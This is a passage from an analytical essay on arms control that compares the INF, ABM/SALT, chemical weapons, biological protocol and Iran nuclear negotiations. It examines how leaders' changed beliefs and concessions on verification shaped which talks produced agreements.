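Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders who meet can form a bond strong enough to make each stop suspecting the other's motives. Marcus Holmes draws on neuroscience in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) to argue that people can read intentions in person that they would miss in a written message. The Geneva summit of November 1985 gives these arguments some support. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev was enthusiastic about the General Staff's plan a few weeks later because he had discovered at Geneva that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

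Meetings with other Western leaders also affected Gorbachev. In March 1987 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, explained to him why Soviet forces frightened Europeans who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Her explanation moved him, and he repeated it in several Politburo discussions of military doctrine.

Gorbachev's opinion of Reagan improved much more slowly than the idea of a personal bond suggests. After Geneva he told a small group that Reagan would make a good neighbour in the country but was a dismal political partner. After Reykjavik he complained to the Politburo that Reagan could not control "his gang" and "appears to be a liar". He may have been saying what his audience wanted to hear, but this evidence suggests the meetings did more to convince him that Reagan hated nuclear weapons than that Reagan was reliable. The effect of the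 meetings is also hard to isolate, because leaders who already want an agreement are more willing to meet.

Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, later said that the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Zubok treats the accident as a turning point because it discredited both the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power and the habit of secrecy. It cannot have started Gorbachev's interest in disarmament, since he had announced the abolition plan three months earlier. It is more likely to have influenced Soviet policy on inspections, because Moscow made its first concessions on them between May and August. But Soviet INF negotiators held out that summer, so the lesson about secrecy did not reach the whole government at once.

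### When Reagan changed

Reagan's change of mind is harder to date than Gorbachev's. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that it came by January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but on 16 January 1984 he gave a speech about the two countries' common interests and the need to reduce the risk of war.

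Fischer attributes the change to events in the autumn of 1983 that made nuclear war seem more real to Reagan. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that left him deeply depressed, and received a briefing on American nuclear war plans. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack them.

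The diary entry is good evidence because it is private and predates the speech. The role of Able Archer is less certain. Historians disagree about how much it alarmed Moscow, and much of the intelligence on the Soviet reaction reached Washington only in the spring of 1984. There are also other explanations for the speech. Reagan was about to run for re-election, and Jack Matlock, who helped draft the speech, has maintained that Reagan always intended to negotiate once he had rebuilt American military strength. If so, Reagan's beliefs need not have changed.

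Other accounts place the change after Reagan met Gorbachev. In 1986 former president Richard Nixon told Gorbachev that the Geneva meeting had had a "slow, but undeniable impact" on Reagan's thinking, although Nixon had an obvious reason to be encouraging. Reagan was still cautious that February, when some of his advisers wanted to dismiss the abolition plan as a publicity stunt. He wrote in his diary that the United States should say it shared the plan's goals and offer to work out the details. He added that if the plan was a stunt, the Soviets would reveal it themselves. He publicly disowned the phrase "evil empire" only in 1988, during a visit to Moscow.

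The two dates may refer to changes in different beliefs. In late 1983 Reagan seems to have realised that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack. He began to think only after 1985 that a particular Soviet leader might keep an agreement. A third belief, that nuclear weapons should be eliminated, hardly changed. Shultz told American arms control officials in January 1986 that Reagan had "wanted all along to get rid of nuclear weapons". The 1983 change probably made Reagan keener to talk, but his government did not improve its INF offer in 1984.

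### Telling a changed belief from a tactic

If a leader has really changed his mind, his private statements should match his public ones, he should make some concessions before getting anything in return, and he should keep going after a setback. Gorbachev meets all three criteria fairly well, though none of them is conclusive evidence of a real change of mind.

Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed to have decided "to end the arms race at all costs", and that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. The entry is private and was written at the time, but it gives an adviser's impression of a public statement. Chernyaev later described the abolition plan as mainly propaganda by the military. Gorbachev gave more direct evidence that May, when he told Foreign Ministry officials in a closed speech that nobody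 could win a world war or the arms race. But after Reykjavik he assured the Politburo that defence spending should stay untouched and that Soviet retaliation must remain inevitable. He needed the Politburo's support, so even the minutes of a secret meeting may not show what he believed.

Moscow made the test moratorium concession before getting any reward, but it gave up little by doing so. Giving up the SS-23 missile in April 1987 is a more convincing concession if Gorbachev believed its official range of 400 km, which put it outside the treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton cite a Soviet briefing note from October 1987 that put its real capability at up to 600 km, counting a modified version, and the people who wrote the note advised against telling the Americans. If Gorbachev already knew about the longer range in April, he was giving up a missile that arguably belonged in the treaty anyway.

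Gorbachev offered larger concessions after each setback. In February 1986 Reagan responded only to the part of Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons that covered intermediate-range missiles, and in October the Reykjavik summit collapsed. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops. A leader who was only bluffing would probably have stopped much earlier. But a leader with a failing economy would also have kept trying, so Gorbachev's persistence doesn't show whether he acted from belief or need.

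Comparing people who faced the same economic need is a better way to separate its effect from that of beliefs. Gorbachev's predecessors saw the decline and did not make his offers. Sokolov, the defence minister, saw it from inside Gorbachev's government and called the SS-23 concession a "state crime". Economic need probably made some retreat from the arms race likely under any Soviet leader. The decision to accept unequal cuts and foreign inspectors as early as 1987 seems to have depended much more on Gorbachev's beliefs.

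### What governments notice about a rival

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an article by Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judge a rival's intentions while events are still unfolding. It uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union.

She tested three ideas about which evidence observers use. The first is that they watch the rival's weapons, and the second is that they respond to costly actions, as Kydd's model predicts. The third is her own idea, selective attention, which holds that different observers notice different things. Leaders rely on their existing theories and on vivid information, especially impressions from meetings, and they sometimes ignore costly signals. Intelligence services concentrate on the rival's military forces because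 they have spent years learning to count and assess them. The documents strongly supported selective attention and gave the other two ideas only mixed support.

Reagan and Shultz revised their view of Soviet intentions, and their personal impressions of Gorbachev played a large part. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987, saw many of the same Soviet concessions but remained suspicious. American intelligence analysts kept focusing on the Soviet arsenal, which helps explain why Gates still dismissed Gorbachev's concessions two weeks before the treaty.

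Vivid evidence can also mislead. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. For Carter, the vivid event was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which he said changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency.

If Yarhi-Milo is right, a leader who wants to reassure a rival has to persuade both the rival's leader and its intelligence analysts, who respond to different evidence. A warm summit may convince a president but not the analysts, who may be impressed by the destruction of missiles before the president is. Inspections are particularly useful for persuading analysts because they produce the kind of data analysts already trust. However, her study covers only two Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals, so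 it cannot show how Soviet leaders and the KGB judged the United States.

### Who can sell a concession

A leader who has changed his mind still has to persuade other people. Political scientists often say that "only Nixon could go to China", because his long record of anti-communism protected him from charges of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea in survey experiments and found that hawks have an advantage at home when they seek better relations with an enemy. Voters had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate. The advantage remained whether the policy succeeded or failed.

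Hawks have this advantage because they rarely sign bad treaties, so their signature is stronger evidence that a treaty is good. Suppose voters think a proposed treaty has a 50% chance of being good for their country. They expect a dove to sign a good treaty 90% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, because he likes treaties. They expect a hawk to sign a good one 60% of the time and a bad one only 10% of the time. If the dove signs, voters should raise their estimate that the treaty is good to only 53% (0.45/0.85). If the hawk signs, they should raise it to 86% (0.30/0.35).

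Kreps, Saunders and Schultz object in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that if hawks regularly made peace, voters would stop regarding them as hawks, and their signatures would be weaker evidence that a treaty is sound. The historical evidence is also mixed, since some studies find that leaders usually act as their reputations suggest. Kreps and her colleagues agree that doves lack credibility when they propose arms reductions, but argue that doves can overcome this by winning endorsements from well-informed legislators. Endorsements can require concessions, as Kennedy found when he needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to back the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

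A leader's reputation may have the opposite effect abroad. In April and May 2021, researchers asked 4,575 American adults to imagine that Russia and the United States were competing over the Arctic in 2027. The Russian president announced that he was closing either one military base or most of his bases there. Some respondents read that he was a hawk, and others that he was a dove. About half read that the United States was locally stronger, with nine bases to Russia's seven, and the others read the reverse. Respondents then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases.

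| Local balance before the gesture | Russian bases closed | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States stronger | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States stronger | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia stronger | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Russia stronger | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

After the smaller gesture, Americans were 31 percentage points more likely to think that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did, whichever side was stronger. The researchers had expected a larger gesture to help a hawk catch up, but when the United States was stronger, closing five bases narrowed the gap only to 28 points. When Russia still had eight bases to America's seven, few people wanted to close any American bases, even if the Russian president seemed sincere. Support for closing some was 26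 points higher when Russia had gone down to two. The size of the concession therefore mattered more than the leader's reputation when the United States was weaker, and less when it was stronger.

These results come from ordinary Americans reacting to a few paragraphs about invented leaders. The researchers found similar reactions among respondents who most resembled political elites in education, income and interest in politics, but they did not survey officials or test how Russians or Chinese would respond to an American gesture.

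Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a concession is most likely to succeed when a hawk leads the country with more domestic opposition and the other country's leader is known as a dove. Reagan and Gorbachev roughly fit this pattern. A concession that satisfies sceptics in one country can easily alarm sceptics in the other. When Shultz worried in April 1987 about defending the treaty in the Senate, Gorbachev jokingly offered to send people to help. Shultz answered that Gorbachev's people would help only if they said the agreement was bad for the Soviet Union.

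Unlike Shultz, Gorbachev did not have to win a vote, but he did have to control his own military. He and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting at which they gave up the SS-23. In May 1987 an amateur West German pilot, Mathias Rust, landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Yazov, who was less likely to resist. Officers who continued to criticise the concession faced threats of party discipline. Opinion surveys are of little use for studying this way of overcoming opposition. But Gorbachev also needed someone the officers respected, much as a dovish American president might need a hawk to vouch for a treaty. By Zubok's account, Akhromeyev played a crucial part in persuading the officers to accept the new disarmament proposals.

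## Comparison of successes and failures

The test ban and INF talks both produced treaties, and the same two rivals dominated both, so these two cases cannot show whether a leader's change of mind or a concession on verification usually leads to an agreement. Talks over other weapons include some failures and are a better test.

### Missile defence and SALT I

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and the United States was considering one of its own. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warning that each side would feel compelled to build more missiles to get through the other's defences, and that both would incur "colossal costs" without becoming safer. In *No Losers*, Perkovich traces two 1972 agreements to this letter: the ABM Treaty and SALT I, which set interim limits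 on long-range missiles.

When Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told him that defences would only speed up the arms race. Kosygin replied angrily that defending one's people was moral and attacking others was not. Yet soon after talks opened in November 1969, Soviet negotiators were willing to limit defences. When the United States proposed in April 1970 to limit each side to one or two ABM sites, they accepted the principle immediately, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

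Soviet records are too thin to show why Moscow changed its mind. Some Soviet physicists had heard McNamara's argument from American colleagues, and in July 1967 Andrei Sakharov urged the leadership to accept the American offer. Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts much of the credit. But Moscow's ABM system was also disappointing, and the builders completed only about half of the planned launchers. By 1969 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, while the new American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, was proposing a dozen ABM sites with electronics he thought the Soviets could not match. Even a Soviet leader who still considered defense moral had good reason to stop a race he expected to lose, so McNamara's argument may have had little to do with the change, although it came after Glassboro.

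American hawks did not change their minds about missile defence either. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to exploit the American lead. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first sites, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then backed strict limits, because Congress would not let them build more than a couple of sites anyway. When Congress seemed more willing to fund sites, they asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and President Richard Nixon agreed.

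Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side relied on national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for Washington's decision to stop asking for inspections, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute that decision largely to changes in Soviet rockets.

The same talks failed where satellites were of little use. By 1970 both countries were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellites could be used to count the missiles but not the warheads on each one. The United States offered to ban these weapons if inspectors could check compliance. The Soviet Union refused inspectors and proposed a ban on production that still allowed testing, which the United States could not have monitored. They agreed on no limits on multiple warheads, and over the next decade both sides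 added thousands of them. The leaders, their beliefs and the year were the same for both weapons, so verification probably explains some of the difference in outcome. It was not the only cause, since the United States was ahead in this technology and many officials were glad to keep it.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In April 1984 in Geneva, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty to ban chemical weapons. It would have let inspectors visit any government-owned site at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union, where the state owned nearly everything, objected that private American companies would escape these inspections. Like the zero option, the proposal required little of the United States as long as the Soviet Union rejected it.

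On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections that the inspected country could not refuse. Two months later Soviet officers showed foreign diplomats their chemical munitions at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, explain this openness by a change in how much secrecy Soviet leaders thought they needed. Earlier leaders had feared that openness would help the American military and make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system, but by the mid-1980s both dangers seemed smaller.

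Washington then had to consider Soviet inspectors at its own secret sites, as it did that same month in the INF talks. In July 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed letting the host restrict what inspectors could see. Britain had been holding practice challenge inspections at its own military bases and had found that managed access could usually protect their secrets. The final text adopted managed access. The host has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and it negotiates with them over what they see there. A three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous.

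The belief that chemical weapons were worth keeping had also weakened. In May 1991, after winning the Gulf War without them, the United States gave up its claimed right to retaliate with chemical weapons and its plan to keep 2% of its stockpile until other states had joined the treaty.

States began signing the convention in January 1993. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Verification relied mostly on routine inspections of declared sites. In the treaty's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, even though several accused others of cheating. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. The right to challenge inspections, which held up the talks for years, has therefore had little practical use, except perhaps as a deterrent. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical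 weapons, but Egel and Vaynman note that few other states followed its example.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The chairman's draft of 2001 used much the same tools as the chemical treaty. States would declare their biodefence laboratories and certain production plants, inspectors would visit some of these at random, and any member could request an investigation of a suspicious site.

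On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. By his account, it failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

The first complaint is plausible because a fermenter that produces vaccine can also produce anthrax. A state needs hundreds of tonnes of chemical weapons for a war, but it can keep a few vials of germs and grow the rest within weeks. An inspector might therefore find nothing at a plant that had made biological weapons the month before. Supporters replied that inspections did not have to prove compliance, because a mismatch between a declaration and what visitors saw would at least justify questions. American negotiators had also pressed for weaker visits during the talks, partly to protect the drug industry, and so helped create the weakness that Mahley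 complained about.

The concern about secrets was also real. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials called this defensive research, but inspectors might not have agreed.

Several developing countries also objected because they wanted fewer controls on exports of biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that could have narrowed the ban. But the American refusal ended the negotiation. President George W. Bush, who had taken office in January, distrusted multilateral arms control, though officials under his predecessor also had doubts. No major leader was pushing hard for the protocol, and since the ban itself would remain in force, rejecting the protocol seemed to have few consequences.

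### Enrichment in Iran

From the mid-2000s, the United States and its partners demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, because an enrichment plant can make bomb material as well as reactor fuel. Iran refused and kept adding centrifuges (enrichment machines), going from fewer than 200 in 2003 to about 19,000 by 2013.

In secret talks in Oman, President Barack Obama's envoys indicated that he could accept limited enrichment in return for strict inspection. Iran then elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who wanted relief from sanctions. An interim deal followed in November 2013, and in July 2015 Iran, the United States and five other powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

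A limit on enrichment could satisfy Washington nearly as well as a ban, as a rough calculation shows. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges produced about 0.9 units a year. All 19,000 running together would have needed about three and a half months, or less if they had started from Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium. The 5,060 that the deal allowed to enrich would have needed about 13 months. American officials gave similar figures, estimating that the deal lengthened the time from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors who watched the plants continuously would notice a breakout within days or weeks, which left most of the year to respond.

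Iran could also have built a secret plant, so inspectors monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. Iran could delay their access to a suspected undeclared site for up to 24 days, which critics said was long enough to hide the evidence. Defenders answered, correctly, that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. But traces of other weapons work, such as tests of explosives, are easier to clean up.

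Both sides made a concession, but only Iran's was on verification. Obama gave way on the enrichment limit because he had concluded that sanctions would not make Iran stop enriching uranium. This was a new belief about cause and effect and did not require him to trust Iran more. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, continued to say that the United States could not be trusted.

The deal was fully in effect for less than three years. President Donald Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 even though Iran was complying, as Perkovich notes. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran suspended inspections. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Khamenei.

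In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They disagreed at once about verification. According to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said his staff would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal. By November inspectors had been to the Bushehr power plant but not to the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. An Iranian deputy foreign minister, quoted in AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026), said the request to inspect them was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry". The Saudi newspaper Okaz, in *إيران تتحدى الوكالة الذرية وترفض تفتيش منشآتها النووية*, reported that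 Tehran also feared inspectors' findings could guide new attacks.

Iran may have other things to hide, but it has good reason to fear that inspectors' reports on what survived a bombing would also show the attacker what to hit next. Inspections that Iran could tolerate in 2015 had become much more dangerous to it by 2026, although the technology was much the same.

### Warships, Iraq and troop ceilings

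After the First World War, the naval powers limited their battleships by treaty, without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new one, and it thought small violations would matter little. Japan accepted a limit of six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to the United States. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, so each side gained an advantage it valued without any leader having to think better of a rival.

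The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made airliners could soon make bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused because, as Coe and Vaynman found in cabinet papers, ministers feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would then see how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein had suspended them by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections. Drawing on recordings of his meetings, Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so to protect his life. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough that inspectors needed to search them. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts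 to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, and within days they were searching a palace. They found no active weapons programmes, but the United States invaded four months later. By then access alone could not change the belief that Iraq was hiding something, and the United States wanted a new government there in any case.

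In the last case, Gorbachev accepted unequal troop ceilings in February 1990. The United States and the Soviet Union would each keep 195,000 troops in Central Europe, and the United States could keep up to 30,000 more elsewhere on the continent. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Yes, Gorbachev Means Business*, written that week, called this a decisive concession that surprised even his foreign minister, and noted that Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary were already asking Soviet forces to leave. Gorbachev gave up an equality he was about to lose anyway, so the concession is weaker evidence about his beliefs than the INF cuts are.

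| Case | Main obstacle | Belief changed | Concession | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922 | Unilateral advantage | None needed | Japan accepted fewer ships; the US accepted weaker bases | Treaty; lapsed in 1936 |
| Test ban, 1963 | Inspection underground | Little change on inspection | Both sides set underground tests aside | Partial ban, still in force |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Value of defences; inspection | Soviet view of defences, for uncertain reasons | US stopped asking for inspections | Agreements; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
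| INF, 1987 | Unilateral advantage, then inspection | Soviet and American views of the rival | Moscow admitted inspectors; Washington asked for fewer | Ban; ended in 2019 |
| Troop ceilings, 1990 | Demand for equal numbers | Unclear | Moscow accepted a lower ceiling | Agreed, then overtaken by Soviet withdrawals |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Challenge inspection | Soviet view of secrecy; value of the weapon | Moscow accepted inspections; Washington diluted them | Ban, still in force |
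| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Inspection; US wish to remove Saddam | None in time | Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 | War |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Detection and secrecy | None | Weaker visits, which satisfied nobody | Rejected |
| Iran, 2015 | Zero enrichment | US view of what sanctions could achieve | Washington accepted enrichment; Iran accepted inspection | Deal; US left in 2018 |

In these cases, the state demanding inspections made concessions at least as often as the closed state did, although accounts of arms control often concentrate on the closed state's decision to admit inspectors. The United States reduced its inspection demands in 1963, 1972, 1987 and 1991, and in 2013 it relaxed the limit itself.

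### How agreements are usually verified

Larger collections of agreements show how typical these cases are. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University gave about 60 specialists and students two days to work with its database of arms control agreements. *Trust but Quantify*, by one of the teams (Wan, Miars and colleagues), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features. The number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access have a weight of 2 each, automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's whole life cycle have 1.5 each, and the independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means have lower weights.

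| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.7 |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.7 |
| JCPOA (2015) | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.8 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. The team thinks politics explains these exceptions better than danger does, and that verification was strongest where two equal rivals could demand it of each other. The JCPOA does not fit that explanation, since it ranked fourth even though only Iran was inspected.

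*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by type of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight. The other three let an outside body check compliance, had states report on themselves, or only committed states to consult. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

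Both studies are quick exercises, and their numbers are rough. The authors chose the weights in the first study themselves. The second study lists SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, though SALT I had no inspectors. Neither study measured whether verification worked. A treaty on battleships or missile silos can work well with only satellites or spies to verify it, but it would still get a low score. A database of agreements contains no failed talks, so it cannot show whether demands for strong verification prevented other deals.

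New START, second in the table, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a while, but Washington did not want to restrict itself while China was building up, according to the Moscow newspaper Kommersant (*Садитесь, тройка!*). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded the week the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant says there is no tacit understanding, and a six-month deal would have run out in August anyway.

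On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no limits. China is estimated to have more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). Beijing wants deep American and Russian cuts before it accepts any limit, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia wants British and French weapons included in any future deal. More inspectors would not resolve this deadlock, because each government is making its own restraint depend on a third country.

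### Six candidate conditions

The models and the two long negotiations suggest six conditions that might help to end a deadlock. A necessary condition should be present in every success, though it may also be present in some failures. If some successes lack a condition, it may be helpful but isn't necessary. The table below separates the full test ban, which failed, from the partial one, and leaves out the troop ceilings because events quickly made them outdated.

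| Case | Feared having no deal | Small lead not decisive | Unrelated secrets safe | Leader overruled opponents | Rival reciprocated | Groundwork done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | | | | | | |
| Naval limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Partial test ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| ABM and SALT I | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| INF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
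| Chemical weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **No agreement** | | | | | | |
| Full test ban | Yes | Disputed | No | Untested | Partly | Partly |
| Iraq | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biological protocol | No | No | No | Untested | No | Yes |

**Fear of the unrestrained race.** Leaders who are comfortable without a deal have little reason to accept its risks. In every success, leaders feared what would happen without a deal, though the danger was not always an arms race. Obama feared having to choose between a war and an Iranian bomb, and the chemical weapons negotiators worried mostly about the weapons spreading to more countries. This broader fear looks necessary for success, but it is clearly not enough, because Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a full test ban and failed to get one.

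The second condition is a belief that a small lead would not decide a war. Leaders who believe this are less tempted to cheat and expect less harm if the other side does. But some officials who accepted the ABM Treaty still thought a lead in missile defence was well worth having. So leaders seem to need only the narrower belief that any violation small enough to escape detection would be too small to matter much. A few hidden SS-20s would not have mattered much, but a few vials of anthrax might.

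**Inspection that spares unrelated secrets** fits the outcomes best. All six successes met this condition, three of them because they needed no inspectors, and none of the three failures did. If the three failures had fallen at random among the nine cases, a condition present in six of them would match the outcomes this well only once in 84 tries. With six conditions to choose from, the chance that at least one would match rises to as much as 7%. The reasoning could also be circular if we infer that secrets were safe from the fact that the parties signed. The evidence is better for the INF and chemical talks, where American officials weighed the risk to their own sites and reduced their demands before the final text. The condition looks necessary, but whether it is met depends on circumstances as well as on the design of the inspection, as Iran's refusals in 2026 show.

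The power to overrule opponents helps a leader but is not necessary. Nixon could not control his own Pentagon and got a treaty by giving each faction something it wanted. According to Perkovich, American leaders usually buy the support of the military and Congress with money for other weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the SALT talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress" into spending more. Saddam had the power to overrule everyone, but it did not help him. Overruling opponents may also produce agreements that do not last. Obama avoided a Senate vote on the Iran deal, which he would have lost, so his successor could leave the deal just by signing an order.

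Successful agreements involve reciprocity partly by definition, because no agreement exists until both sides accept something. It is more useful to ask whether a rival notices the first step. The clearest failure is Iraq, which destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in secret in 1991, without inspectors, and got no credit for it. States that exchange concessions at one conference, as the naval powers did, don't face this problem, so a visible first step matters mainly when states make concessions in turn.

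Technical groundwork saves time but does not guarantee an agreement. Practice inspections showed British officials that they could protect their bases, and the IAEA already had decades of experience when it began monitoring the Iran deal. But years of expert work on biological verification did not produce a protocol. Groundwork also does not have to be finished before a treaty is written, as long as someone can do the checking by the time it begins. The INF negotiators wrote an imaging machine into their treaty before anyone had built one.

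The list omits trust because states reached several of these agreements without much of it. Egel and Vaynman point out that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good, and that each needs to judge that the other also benefits. The INF and START talks began while the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violating earlier agreements.

### Selection bias and hostile aims

Studying only famous treaties can make changed leader beliefs and verification concessions seem more reliable than they are. Suppose leaders changed their beliefs in 40 of 100 deadlocks, and that eight of those 40 ended in agreement, as did two of the other 60. Changed beliefs would then appear in 80% of the agreements, but only 20% of the deadlocks with changed beliefs would have ended in agreement. That is still much higher than the 3% for the rest, so changed beliefs would have made agreement more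 likely, even though most of them did not lead to one.

The real proportions are unknown, partly because talks that never began leave few records. The failures in this comparison support the same conclusion as the invented numbers. Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections in December 1962 but did not get a full test ban. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but left without an agreement. Iraq let inspectors into its palaces but was still invaded. Including failures reduces the bias but does not remove it, because these failures are also well known and are not a random sample.

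Trachtenberg's objection that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order does not depend on how the cases are chosen. His main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that leaving both countries undefended against missiles would discourage the Soviet Union from building more of them, but the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty.

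He is right about the sequence, but the ABM Treaty limited defences, and both sides kept those very small for thirty years. The offensive build-up was mostly in warheads per missile, which SALT I had not limited and which the United States was also increasing quickly. The motive he finds in Moscow was also present in Washington, where Laird and Packard wanted a four-to-one advantage. They did not get it, and both countries signed anyway. Wanting to get ahead makes bargaining harder, but it rules out a deal only if no terms are better for both sides than the race.

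Some rivals do reach that point. The naval limits held while Japan was reasonably content with its position in Asia, and collapsed in the 1930s when Japan decided to overturn the order there. Better verification would not have saved them. We cannot tell from these cases whether Russia and China are in that position today, because that depends on their present intentions. Putin's offer to keep the New START limits is some evidence against Trachtenberg's claim that Moscow has no interest in mutual restraint. But Russia risked little by making the offer, having suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, and since Washington did not take it up, nobody learned whether Putin meant it.

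## The record of US–China talks on advanced AI

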